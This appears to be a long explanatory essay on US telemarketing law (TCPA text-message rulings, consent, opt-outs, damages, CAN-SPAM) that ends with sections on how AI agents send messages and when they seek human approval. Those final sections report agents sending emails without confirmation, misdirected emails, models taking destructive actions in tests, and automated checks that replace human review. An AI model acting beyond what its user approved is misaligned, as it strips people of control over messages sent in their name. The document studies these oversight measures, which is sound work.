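McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued over unsolicited faxes on behalf of itself and other recipients. During the case, the FCC ruled that the TCPA's fax provisions do not cover faxes that people receive through an online service. The lower courts considered themselves bound by that ruling, which removed many recipients from the case. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a district court must interpret the statute for itself. Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First-in-the-Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026) explains that the Hobbs Act, which governs challenges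 to FCC orders, does not bind district courts to the agency's reading, though they still owe it appropriate respect.

*McLaughlin* allows a court to reject an FCC reading that helped senders, such as the 2020 ruling on texting platforms, as well as one that hurt them. Defendants have had some notable successes. For example, *TCPA Reset* (Bond and Ricci, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit has rejected the FCC's requirement of written consent for some marketing calls.

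Courts seem likely to agree with the FCC that AI-generated voices are artificial, even without relying on its ruling, because a synthetic voice is about as clear an example of an artificial voice as there could be. A company sued over AI calls could now argue that the FCC was wrong by citing the Ninth Circuit's definition of a voice as sound from the human larynx, which a computer does not have. But under that definition no voice could be artificial, and the word "artificial" in the statute would have no purpose.

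### Whether a text is a telephone call

The FCC's position that texts count as calls has proved more vulnerable. The agency has long held that position, and in 2024 it extended the do-not-call registry's protections to texts. But section 227(c)(5), which lets people sue over do-not-call violations, covers someone who has received "more than one telephone call" within 12 months from the same company in breach of the rules.

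The Seventh Circuit decided *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* on 14 July 2026. The plaintiffs said that Blackstone kept marketing home sleep tests to them after they had replied "STOP" or joined the registry. Some of the marketing came by voice call, but TCPAWorld's *Texts Are Not Calls* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs never argued that the calls alone could support their case, so their case depended on the texts.

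The court began with what "telephone call" meant in 1991, when Congress passed the TCPA. Dictionaries of the time described a telephone as an instrument for reproducing sounds, and nobody sent a text message until 1992. The court then compared the provision creating the right to sue, which mentions only calls, with nearby provisions that refer to a "telephone solicitation", which the statute defines as a "telephone call or message". Mondaq's *Do Text Messages Still Trigger TCPA National And Internal DNC Claims Post-McKesson?* quotes the court's conclusion that texts "are better understood as messages, not calls".

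The Ninth Circuit had reached a different result in *Howard* six months earlier. Although Howard lost, the court held that the text he received was a call. It defined a call as an attempt to communicate by telephone and reasoned that a text intrudes on the recipient much as a ringing phone does, by lighting up the screen, making a sound or vibrating.

The Seventh Circuit considered *Howard* and was not persuaded, partly because *Howard* arose under section 227(b), which contains the autodialer and voice rules. TCPAWorld therefore expects lawyers to argue over whether the two courts disagree. They seem to, because one of the provisions in *Howard* uses the phrase "telephone call", as the do-not-call provision does, and the Ninth Circuit found that a text satisfied it. It would be strange for the phrase to include texts in one part of a section and exclude them in another, though the surrounding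 language could justify it.

The Seventh Circuit has the stronger argument about the wording, but it is not conclusive. The TCPA also refers to calls that use a recorded voice "to deliver a message", so "message" can mean what a call carries rather than an alternative to calling. In interpreting the law's purpose, the Ninth Circuit stressed privacy, while the Seventh Circuit pointed out that Congress was also concerned about sales calls tying up lines that people needed in emergencies, which texts do not do. Both concerns are genuine, but someone who has asked a company to stop texting is more likely to be complaining about the intrusion.

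District courts are divided too. Squire Patton Boggs' *Unconsented Texts to DNC Numbers*, written soon after *Steidinger*, says that at least twice as many courts had found that texts are calls as had found that they are not. The balance has been shifting since. National Law Review's *Text Messages and the TCPA* lists dismissals by courts in Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Ohio, Missouri, Colorado and Virginia, though some courts in New Jersey and New York have disagreed. Some judges have gone further than the Seventh Circuit and excluded mobile numbers from the do-not-call provisions.

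Some courts have ruled for plaintiffs more because of precedent than because they agreed with them. Mondaq's *Is a Text Message a Call?* describes a district court in the Ninth Circuit that agreed with the defendant about the ordinary meaning of "telephone call" but let the case proceed because it believed an earlier appeals decision required it to.

In November 2026, federal courts in two of Texas's four districts also sided with senders. One of the cases, *Starling v. What If Holdings*, shows how much money can depend on the definition. According to National Law Review's *2 Down, 2 More to Go*, the plaintiff said the company had sent at least 24 marketing texts to her registered number. At up to $500 each, she could have claimed $12,000, but the court dismissed her case on 16 November.

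The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has not decided the question. The parties to an appeal in the Eleventh Circuit agreed to dismiss it in July. Other appeals are pending, and the disagreement makes Supreme Court review more likely. For now, whether a case survives may depend on where it is filed. If the marketer sent two texts each to 3,000 people on the registry, without permission or any other exception, a class action in California could seek up to $3 million, while the same people could not sue under this provision in Illinois.

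The texts can still be unlawful in Illinois, because the registry rules apply to them and the FCC can enforce those rules. The Seventh Circuit called repeated unwanted texts a nuisance but left the remedy to the FCC. Autodialed texts remain a separate matter. State laws such as Florida's may let recipients sue even if the federal claim fails.

The table applies these rules to four messages that a company might send to a customer's mobile phone without any exception or exemption.

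| Message | Autodialer rule | Voice rule | Do-not-call rules, if it is marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text that an employee types and sends to one person | No consent needed, because she dials the number herself | No consent needed, because the text has no audible voice | Apply if the number is on the registry, but courts disagree about whether the recipient can sue |
| One text sent to 3,000 people from a stored list | Usually no consent needed after *Duguid*, because the system does not generate the numbers | No consent needed | Same as for the typed text |
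| A call that plays a recording | Needs consent only if the system can generate numbers | Needs consent, even if a person launches the call or chooses the clips | Apply if the number is on the registry, and the recipient can sue after more than one call in 12 months |
| A call in which an AI voice speaks | Same as for the recorded call | Needs consent because the voice is artificial, even if a person presses dial | Same as for the recorded call |

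## Obtaining, proving and withdrawing consent

Suppose a heating company wants to call its 3,000 customers' mobile phones and play a recorded voice message. Because the voice is recorded, the company needs each customer's consent, whatever equipment dials the numbers. It must get the right form of consent, keep evidence of it, and stop calling anyone who withdraws it.

### The form of consent

The form of consent required depends on whether the recording advertises anything. A call that only reminds a customer of her furnace check on Tuesday at ten is informational and needs "prior express consent". The FCC's rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, does not define that phrase. The customer can consent orally, and the FCC has generally treated giving the company her phone number as enough.

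If the recording adds "and ask about 20% off a new furnace", the company needs prior express written consent, because that requirement covers any call that "includes or introduces an advertisement". Charities' calls to mobiles and some healthcare messages need only ordinary prior express consent.

For a customer called Ana Ruiz, the written agreement might read: "Northside Heating may make marketing calls to me on 555-0142 using an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice. I do not have to agree to this in order to buy anything." If she signs it, it contains everything the rule requires, because it names the seller and the number, describes the technology, and states that she can buy without agreeing.

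An electronic signature counts if it is valid under federal or state contract law, so a ticked box on a website can be enough. The company must make the disclosure apparent to a reasonable consumer and keep it distinct from the advertising copy, so a sentence in pale grey type below the "Buy" button would probably not meet this standard.

The rule is less clear about rewards for consenting. If Northside gave $10 off to customers who agreed, Ruiz could still buy at full price, so the company could argue that it had not required her consent. But the rule also forbids requiring consent indirectly, and a large enough discount could look like an indirect requirement.

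Being a customer does not replace written consent. If Ruiz bought a furnace from Northside in May 2026, a live salesperson may call her for 18 months afterward, even if her number is on the do-not-call registry, unless she tells the company to stop. Northside still may not play her a recorded sales pitch without that consent. The FCC once exempted automated calls to existing customers' home lines, but its 2012 order ended the exemption for recorded marketing and introduced the written consent requirement.

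Some informational messages to mobiles need no consent, provided the recipient doesn't pay for them. A delivery company may send one notice per package, plus extra notices for failed deliveries that need a signature. A bank may send up to three fraud alerts about one event over three days, and a clinic may send one reminder a day, up to three a week. None of these messages may contain advertising, and all must offer a way to opt out.

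### Keeping proof

If Ruiz sues, Northside has to prove that she consented. A database entry reading "consent: yes" does not prove that Northside made the disclosure or that Ruiz agreed. The business must prove both, according to *Express Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Calls and Texts to Take Effect*, a law firm's note from when the written-consent rule took effect.

| What Northside must show | Evidence it could keep |
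|---|---|
| Ruiz agreed | Her electronic signature, with the date and time |
| She agreed to calls on this number | The number as she entered it |
| She saw the required disclosure | A copy of the web page as it looked that day |
| She authorized Northside | The wording of the agreement, with the company's name in it |

The copy of the web page is probably the easiest item to lose. If Northside redesigns its website in June and saves only the customers' answers, it may not be able to show in 2028 what they were answering. People generally have four years to sue under the TCPA, so the company should keep a copy of the old page for at least four years after its last call to anyone who signed up there.

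A company that buys a list of customers' details will find it harder to prove consent, because the seller holds the evidence. The buyer should get the consent records before calling anyone. The seller's promise that everyone on the list has "opted in" will be of little use if the seller has closed by the time of the lawsuit.

Even a complete consent record can go out of date. If Ruiz gives up her number and the phone company assigns it to someone else, her signature does not authorize Northside to call the new holder. Northside may not know that the number has been reassigned.

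The FCC therefore set up the Reassigned Numbers Database. Phone companies report each month which numbers their customers have permanently given up. Northside can submit Ruiz's number with the date of her consent, and an answer of "no" means that the database shows no disconnection since then. If Northside then calls the stranger, it escapes liability if it can prove that it checked the database and that the answer was wrong. A company that never checked gets no protection from this provision, even if it made an honest mistake.

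### Withdrawing consent

Under the rule that applied until 25 November 2026, a customer could withdraw consent by any reasonable method. Replying "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe" to a text always counted. Using a key-press menu during a call, or a website or telephone number the company provided for opting out, also always counted. A company also had to act on other words, such as "please leave me alone", if a reasonable person would understand them as a request to stop.

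A customer who used some other channel, such as an email or a voicemail, had to produce evidence of her request. The law then presumed that she had withdrawn consent, but the company could try to show that her method was unreasonable.

The FCC changed this in the order it adopted on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review, a company may now choose one or more of the three listed methods and ignore requests made any other way, if it clearly discloses the chosen method in every call or text. If Northside's texts end with "Reply STOP to opt out", it must accept all seven words but can ignore "please leave me alone". A company that chooses no exclusive method must still honour any reasonable request.

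Companies had complained that staff had to read unusual replies, which was slow and expensive. An energy trade group also alleged that some people avoided the obvious opt-out words so that they could sue when the texts continued. Some people may do this, but the new rule also affects those who don't, such as a customer who skips the last line of a text and replies in her own words. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, nevertheless supported exclusive methods, provided they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed.

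Courts might not accept the change. Since *McLaughlin*, they can interpret the TCPA for themselves, and a judge could decide that a person who plainly says "stop calling me" has withdrawn her consent, even if she didn't use the company's preferred method. A cautious company would act on any clear request it notices.

Under both rules, the company must honour a request within a reasonable time, and at most ten business days after receiving it. If Ruiz replies "stop" on Wednesday 2 December 2026, the company has until 16 December at the latest. A company whose software removes numbers overnight would struggle to justify waiting that long. The FCC has asked whether to shorten the limit to seven business days, which would move the deadline in this example to 11 December.

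The company may send one text to confirm that it has received her request, as long as the text contains no marketing. If the company sends it within five minutes, the FCC presumes that her original consent covers it.

### How much one "stop" stops

In 2024 the FCC adopted a rule, known as the "revoke-all" requirement, under which one request to stop would have ended every automated call and text that needed the customer's consent. FCC staff postponed it from April 2025 to April 2026, and then to 31 January 2027. The September order replaces it from 25 November 2026, before it would have taken effect.

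The requirement was a problem because people often want some of a company's messages but not others. Suppose a bank texts a customer payment reminders and login codes. If she replied "stop" to a reminder, the bank would also have had to stop sending the codes, even though she might still need them.

Under the new rule, the bank may treat her reply as covering only payment reminders, so it does not have to stop its marketing. Marketing still counts as a single category, so replying "stop" to one advertisement ends all automated marketing from that company.

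The published draft of the FCC's order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), reports that no commenter opposed changing the revoke-all requirement. It also cites a survey in which 62% of respondents worried that the requirement would make their bank stop sending all messages, including fraud alerts. The survey was put forward by the American Bankers Association, so it is weaker evidence than the support for the change from consumer groups, which had no commercial reason to want more texts.

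Those groups set a condition, however. The National Consumer Law Center supported separate categories only if companies also gave people an automated way to stop everything at once. The FCC allowed the categories immediately and asked for further comment on the condition. In the meantime, a customer who wants none of the bank's four kinds of informational text may have to send four replies.

The company also defines the categories. If it separates "payment reminders" from "account updates", but the updates also remind people to pay, a customer could reply "stop" to a payment reminder and get nearly the same text the following week. National Law Review's *FCC Revises TCPA Opt-Out Rules* advises companies to make sure their categories match the content of their messages. Disputes about withdrawal already lead to many class actions, and some will probably now depend on how companies defined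 their categories.

### One consent for many sellers

Two appeals courts have also made consent easier to obtain. The first case concerned comparison websites. A homeowner who asks such a site for roofing quotes may tick a box agreeing to calls from its "marketing partners", whose names she can find only by following a link. If 40 partners each make three recorded calls, she gets 120 calls from ticking that box.

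The FCC called this the "lead generator loophole". A rule it published in the Federal Register (2024) would have made comparison sites get consent for one seller at a time. The calls would also have had to relate to the website's subject, so a request for roofing quotes could not have led to calls about life insurance.

The rule was due to take effect on 27 January 2025. Three days earlier, the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*. The court reasoned that Congress required "prior express consent" in its ordinary sense, which lets a person consent to calls from several companies at once, or about several subjects. The FCC could implement that requirement but not add to it.

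This is a reasonable account of what consent can be, since a person could knowingly agree to calls from 40 roofers, but the FCC was worried about people who had agreed without knowing it. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), the notice that removed the one-to-one rule, restores the earlier definition, under which the customer must sign an agreement that "clearly authorizes the seller" to call. A homeowner can therefore still argue that she did not clearly authorize a company whose name appeared only behind a link. But she would have to sue to make that argument, whereas the rule would have prevented many of the calls.

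### Oral consent to marketing

The second case, *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*, concerned whether consent had to be in writing. Radley Bradford gave his mobile number to a Texas pest-control company when he signed up for a service plan. The company later called him with recorded messages asking him to schedule "renewal inspections". He scheduled the inspections and renewed the plan four times. He then brought a class action, arguing that the calls were marketing and that he had never consented to them in writing.

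The district court ruled for the company because it considered the calls informational and Bradford had provided his number. While his appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin*, and the Fifth Circuit asked both sides to address it. On 25 February 2026, the Fifth Circuit also ruled for the company, but on a broader ground that made the purpose of the calls irrelevant.

The TCPA requires "prior express consent" for recorded calls to mobiles and does not distinguish marketing from other calls. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Confirms* (2026), the Fifth Circuit found that when Congress passed the law, "express consent" meant consent given either orally or in writing. The court therefore declined to apply the FCC's requirement of written consent.

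The FCC left itself open to this argument in 2012, when it created the written form of consent and acknowledged that the TCPA did not specify the kind of consent required. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* recounts that the FCC claimed discretion to fill the gap and wanted to match the FTC's rule on recorded sales calls. That aim was sensible, but courts no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute leaves a gap.

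The court's application of its own definition is less convincing. It described express consent as "requiring no inference or implication to supply its meaning", but Bradford had said that the company could contact him, which is not quite the same as saying that it could play him recordings. The court relied partly on evidence that he never objected and kept renewing, which shows consent only by inference. That inference is fair for the later calls, since by then he knew what they were like, but weaker for the first.

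The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Bradford* binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026) notes. The Eleventh Circuit reviewed an FCC rule directly, so its decision removed that rule for the whole country. *Bradford* was a private lawsuit, and it left the FCC's written-consent requirement in place. JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* concludes that companies still need written consent wherever courts have not disturbed the FCC's requirement.

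The FCC has not followed the Fifth Circuit so far. Its rules still required written consent in July 2026, and the September order dealt with withdrawal and bank alerts rather than the form of consent. Even in Texas, the FTC's rule requires a written agreement for recorded sales calls, so a company that relies on oral consent could win a TCPA lawsuit and still face FTC enforcement.

Oral consent also makes proof harder. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Says You Can’t Write “Written” into the TCPA* predicts that companies will rely on account notes, call logs and recordings. A recording in which the customer says "yes, call me about offers" is good evidence, and much stronger than a salesperson's note that she agreed, especially if the salesperson earns a commission. A national company would do better to keep using the signed form, which takes little more than a box on a web page.

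### What a mistake costs

If the marketer in the opening example used an autodialer to send two texts to each of its 3,000 people without consent, it would owe $3 million for 6,000 violations, or up to $9 million if a court tripled the award. It would owe the same for making two prerecorded calls to each person.

Few companies ignore consent altogether. The table shows the cost of smaller faults in a campaign that calls 3,000 people twice each, using invented but plausible error rates.

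| Fault | People affected | At $500 a call | If tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent from anyone | 3,000 | $3,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Lost consent records for 2% | 60 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Reassigned numbers, 1% | 30 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Ten ignored opt-outs | 10 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

A court is most likely to triple the award when a company ignored people's opt-outs, because it knew, or could easily have known, that they had told it to stop. Calling a reassigned number is more often an innocent mistake, but the caller still owes the $500 even then.

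The Seventh Circuit's do-not-call ruling prevents some text recipients from claiming this money. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) says the ruling creates a potentially significant defence for businesses.

These sums are far larger than what a campaign usually earns. If 30 of the 3,000 people buy something and the company makes $40 on each sale, its profit is $1,200. It would lose money on average if the chance of having to pay the full $3 million were above one in 2,500. Lawyers have a strong incentive to sue because they can combine 3,000 claims of $1,000 that people may not bother to pursue individually.

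A company with a known address and a bank account should therefore take consent seriously, and comments to the FCC suggest that many do. In them, companies describe systems for recognizing unusual opt-outs and worry that useful messages might stop. This is evidence that the law changes what legitimate businesses do, although companies that want looser rules have an incentive to exaggerate the burden.

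Consent rules can also have unwelcome effects, such as limiting fraud alerts. Until November, the exemption for these alerts covered only numbers that customers had given their banks. The FCC has now extended it to numbers obtained from an authorized family member, a customer's incoming call or another bank's records. Consumer groups also supported the change, presumably because people want to know when their accounts are under attack.

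### Callers who ignore the law

The damages do little to deter a fraudster whom nobody can find. Someone who calls from abroad under a false number to steal card details is already committing a more serious crime, and a requirement to get signed consent will not stop them.

The FCC still receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about anything else. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 53 billion robocalls in 2024, or roughly 155 per person. It classified about half as telemarketing or scams and most of the rest as reminders and alerts. These figures only roughly indicate how many callers ignored the law, because some telemarketers had consent and some reminders may have gone to people who had withdrawn it.

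Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between the 2021 and 2024 fiscal years, although Duguid had predicted a flood of robocalls if the Supreme Court narrowed the autodialer definition, as it did in April 2021. The fall doesn't prove that the earlier autodialer rule was useless, because phone companies also began verifying caller ID on a large scale in mid-2021, and some people may have given up complaining. The figures also predate *Bradford* and the new opt-out rules, so they cannot show the effect of either.

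One large case suggests that blocking calls works against callers of this kind. In 2021 a group of companies made more than five billion recorded calls about car warranties in three months. At $500 a call, the recipients could have claimed $2.5 trillion, which nobody could have collected. In July 2022 the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying the group's calls. By the time it fined the group nearly $300 million in August 2023, calls of this type had fallen by 99%, according to the FCC. The fall came before the fine, so it was mostly due to the blocking.

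Alongside the consent requirements for callers, the FCC's rules now include many duties for phone companies that don't depend on the caller's willingness to obey the law. A phone company must respond within 24 hours when investigators ask where a suspicious call came from. It must also know its customers, take effective steps to stop new customers from making illegal calls, and block calls that appear to come from invalid numbers.

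The consent rule still helps control fraud indirectly. An investigator who finds a million prerecorded sales calls does not have to prove that each one contained a lie. If the caller cannot show that the recipients consented, the calls were illegal even if the message was true, and a lack of consent is usually much quicker to establish than fraud.

### Marketing email

If Northside advertised its furnaces by email instead, it would not need anyone's consent. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law passed in 2003, lets a business send marketing email to strangers until they object. The email must truthfully identify the sender, avoid a deceptive subject line, and include a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender has ten business days to honour an opt-out request, the same limit as for calls and texts.

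Enforcement is also much weaker. The FTC, state authorities and internet providers can bring cases under CAN-SPAM, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per email, but ordinary recipients cannot sue. If Northside kept emailing Ruiz after she opted out, she could report the company but could not claim $500.

There is a good argument for treating email more leniently than phone calls. An email doesn't interrupt its recipient the way a ringing phone does, and software can filter out most junk before the recipient sees it. Requiring consent for email would also make it harder for new businesses to approach possible customers, and honest firms would bear most of that burden because fraudsters would ignore the requirement.

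An opt-out system is weak because it limits each sender separately. If 200 companies each send Ruiz one lawful email, she gets 200 emails before she can refuse any of them, and opting out of all 200 does not stop the next company from writing. This matters more now that software has made it very easy to write to strangers. Jeff Sebo, for example, received 50 messages from iLands agents in one week. CAN-SPAM may not even cover many of these messages, because it applies mainly to email that advertises or promotes something, and an agent asking a researcher for data is not obviously doing either.

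## How AI agents send messages and when they ask a person first

A person can approve an AI agent's message only if the software pauses before sending it and shows them what it will send. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, can do this. But Anthropic's users can turn the pause off, and in October 2026 the company announced that the pause would no longer be the default for many of them.

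Suppose Ana Ruiz asks an agent to move her furnace check from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent searches her mailbox for the appointment, finds Northside Heating's address and drafts an email. To send it, the agent produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, "send email") and supplies the recipient, subject and text. Ordinary software receives the request and either passes it to the mail service at once or asks Ruiz to approve it and holds it until she answers.

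Posting on a website works in much the same way. A telephone call is harder to approve because the agent composes most of its words during the conversation. Ruiz could approve the number, the purpose and the opening sentence, but not the rest. Her approval would not replace any consent the law requires from the person who hears the artificial voice.

An agent may also have several ways to send the same email. VentureBeat reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail. If there is none, it uses the Chrome browser, and it operates the rest of the screen only as a last resort. Claude clicks, types and fills out forms in the browser using the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The connector and the browser have separate permission settings. If Ruiz sets the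 Gmail connector to ask before every send, that setting may not cover an email that Claude types into the Gmail website.

### What the person sees

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a user asking Operator, an early browser agent, to email a request for a password reset. Operator drafted the email, told the user whom it would go to, and asked whether to send it, with the draft open on the screen. The user could check the recipient and read the text, which is enough for a short email with no attachments.

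Ruiz might need to see more. The agent might mention in its draft that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, which it found in her calendar. This is true and relevant, but she may not want her heating company to know. She would probably notice the sentence if the software showed her the whole email, but not if it showed only "Email Northside Heating to reschedule".

A reply can also include older messages below the new text, or go to people copied on the original email. If the prompt shows only the file name of an attachment, Ruiz cannot tell whether the attachment is the right version. A prompt about one email also doesn't show that the agent has already sent 40 others that day.

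She may also want to know where the agent got its facts. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude's responses cite the emails and calendar events it used, with links to the originals where available. She can use these to check that the appointment is on Tuesday, though checking takes longer than clicking "approve".

### Which messages need approval

Before an agent can send anything from Ruiz's account, the mail provider has to grant it access. When a user connects Claude to Gmail, permission to send email appears on Google's sign-in screen. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe two steps for Microsoft 365. An administrator of Microsoft Entra, which controls access to a company's accounts, must consent to the new permissions, and an administrator must then enable the sending tools. These permissions determine whether the agent can send email at all, but they don't require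 anyone to look at a particular message.

OpenAI relies on the model behind ChatGPT agent to recognize when to ask the user first. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before finalizing actions that affect the world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's help page for the agent describes "user confirmations for high-impact actions". If the model classifies a routine email as low-impact, it might send it without asking, even if the email mentions a hospital appointment.

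Anthropic relies more on settings. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* says that the Gmail tools for reading default to "Always allow", while those for writing and deleting default to "Needs approval". Users can change these defaults. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization's owners decide whether members may let Claude send email without asking each time.

The approval default does not apply in Auto mode, where an automated check replaces the user's review of Claude's actions. Anthropic says Claude can send an email in this mode without asking unless the check flags it as risky or the organization requires approval. Anthropic also warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve emails themselves can choose Manual mode, or set the sending tool to "Always ask" if that option is available.

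Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026, in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. If Ruiz subscribes to one of these plans, connects Gmail and changes nothing, Claude may send her email to Northside before she has seen it. She would have asked for an email without approving its wording.

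Another Anthropic page still describes the Gmail connector as read-only. An administrator who relied on that page might enable the connector for employees without deciding whether Claude may send their email.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that users can choose from in the browser. The table compares them with the Gmail connector and ChatGPT agent.

| Product and mode | When it asks before sending a message |
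|---|---|
| Claude's Gmail connector, Manual | Before each message, unless the user has changed the setting and any organization owner allows it |
| Claude's Gmail connector, Auto | If the automated check flags the message or the organization requires approval |
| Claude in Chrome, Manual | Before each action, unless the user has allowed everything on that website |
| Claude in Chrome, Auto | When the automated check blocks an action and Claude finds no safer way to proceed |
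| Claude in Chrome, Skip | Generally never, and no automated check reviews the message |
| ChatGPT agent | When the model recognizes that the action needs confirmation |

Auto mode is the default in the newer version of the Chrome side panel. In every mode, Anthropic says, Claude must ask before entering potentially sensitive information into a website, which might cover the hospital appointment. Claude is never allowed to make purchases or permanently delete emails. Anthropic does not list sending a message among the actions that require asking or those that are prohibited, but it advises users to stay close for "messages sent as you".

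Even on a website where the user has allowed all actions, Claude asks before downloading a file, yet it may send a message without asking. This is odd, because the user can delete a downloaded file but can't delete an email from somebody else's inbox. One possible explanation is that software can easily recognize a download, whereas sending a message through a website may look like any other click.

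### When nobody is there to answer

Waiting for approval is particularly inconvenient when an agent works on a schedule. Since July 2026, users of Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating longer tasks, have been able to schedule work that runs even when all their devices are offline. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can also schedule recurring tasks.

Suppose a landlord sets up an agent to send an email at 6 p.m. on the first of each month to every tenant whose rent is late. If the agent waits for his approval and he is on a flight, the emails may not go out until the next day. If it doesn't wait, a tenant who paid at 5:55 may still get an email demanding the rent. By setting up the task, the landlord has approved the messages before they are written, when he knows their purpose but not whether the facts in each one will be right.

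In 2025, OpenAI dealt with some of this risk by requiring the user to be present. When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser in an email or bank account, Watch Mode paused the work if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI's help page still lists a version of Watch Mode for certain sites, though the feature can't make the user read the screen.

AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted by MIT, notes that the agent can ask for the user's feedback but can sometimes continue without it. It gives checking out a shopping cart as an example of a task that needs the user. Continuing without a reply may be useful when an agent is choosing between two train timetables, but silence is poor evidence that the user has approved an email, because the user may be asleep.

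Auto mode is better suited to unattended work than manual approval because the automated check can review actions at any hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If this happens overnight, the agent presumably has to wait for a person.

Some agents also start work without a new request. On 21 October, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, which it describes as a proactive agent. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes an agent that joins workplace conversations without anyone mentioning it, within permissions the organization has set. A mistake in its messages to colleagues is easier to correct than one in an email to a customer.

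### How reliably agents ask

OpenAI measures what it calls confirmation recall: of the actions that need confirmation, the percentage before which the agent asked.

| System | Test | Confirmation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Relevant actions in general | 91.0% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High-stakes communications | 99.9% |
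| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | General confirmation | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High-risk confirmation | 99% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a summary of the developer's own report. Tabbit's *GPT-5.6 Terra System Card* (2026) gives the report's date. The tests may have changed between models, so the small differences don't show a trend. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

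The difference between ordinary and high-stakes messages matters more. If 1,000 messages need confirmation, an agent with 93% recall sends 70 of them without asking, while one with 99.9% recall sends one. Ruiz's email to Northside would probably count as ordinary. Its harm comes from a single sentence, so an agent that judges the stakes by the type of task could miss the harm.

Recall doesn't measure unnecessary questions, either, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be tiring to use. To compare agents fairly, a company would also need to know how often each one interrupts users needlessly.

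Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI tested Operator on 100 requests like those it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. These five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. This is close to the rate at which Operator asked for confirmation, so the estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake when asked. On that assumption, about 0.5 of the five serious errors would remain. If users caught only 13.6% of the mistakes shown to them, as people did in the coding experiment described below, about 4.4 would remain. A user who reads the confirmation should catch an email to the wrong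 person more easily than a dangerous command, since she knows whom she meant to write to.

Newer models may make fewer mistakes. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Reviewers would then have fewer bad messages to catch, but also less practice at finding them.

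### Whether people read what they approve

The best recent data on approval come from Claude Code, where the prompts usually concern computer commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Careful users would do the same if 97% of the commands were fine, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. Like a brokerage's approval records, it shows what people decided but not how well they made those decisions.

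Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes some of this behaviour to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts.

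To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that people had approved, and people rejected only six that the check had allowed. Requiring commands to pass both would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone.

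People also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

Brokerages could test principals with planted faults in the same way. The earlier example had 2,000 promotional emails a day, 20 of them faulty. If principals did no better than these testers, they would stop fewer than three of the faulty emails a day instead of 15, and the cost of stopping each one would rise from about $220 to about $1,200, which would make approval much less attractive.

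Principals should do better than the testers, though, because they have passed an exam, answer to a regulator and are employed to find faults. The testers wanted to finish a coding task, and none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also published the results to justify making Auto mode the default, so an independent repetition would be valuable, preferably with people working on their own projects.

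The study also doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Gusto, a payroll company that uses Auto mode, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless, though Anthropic takes it as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks.

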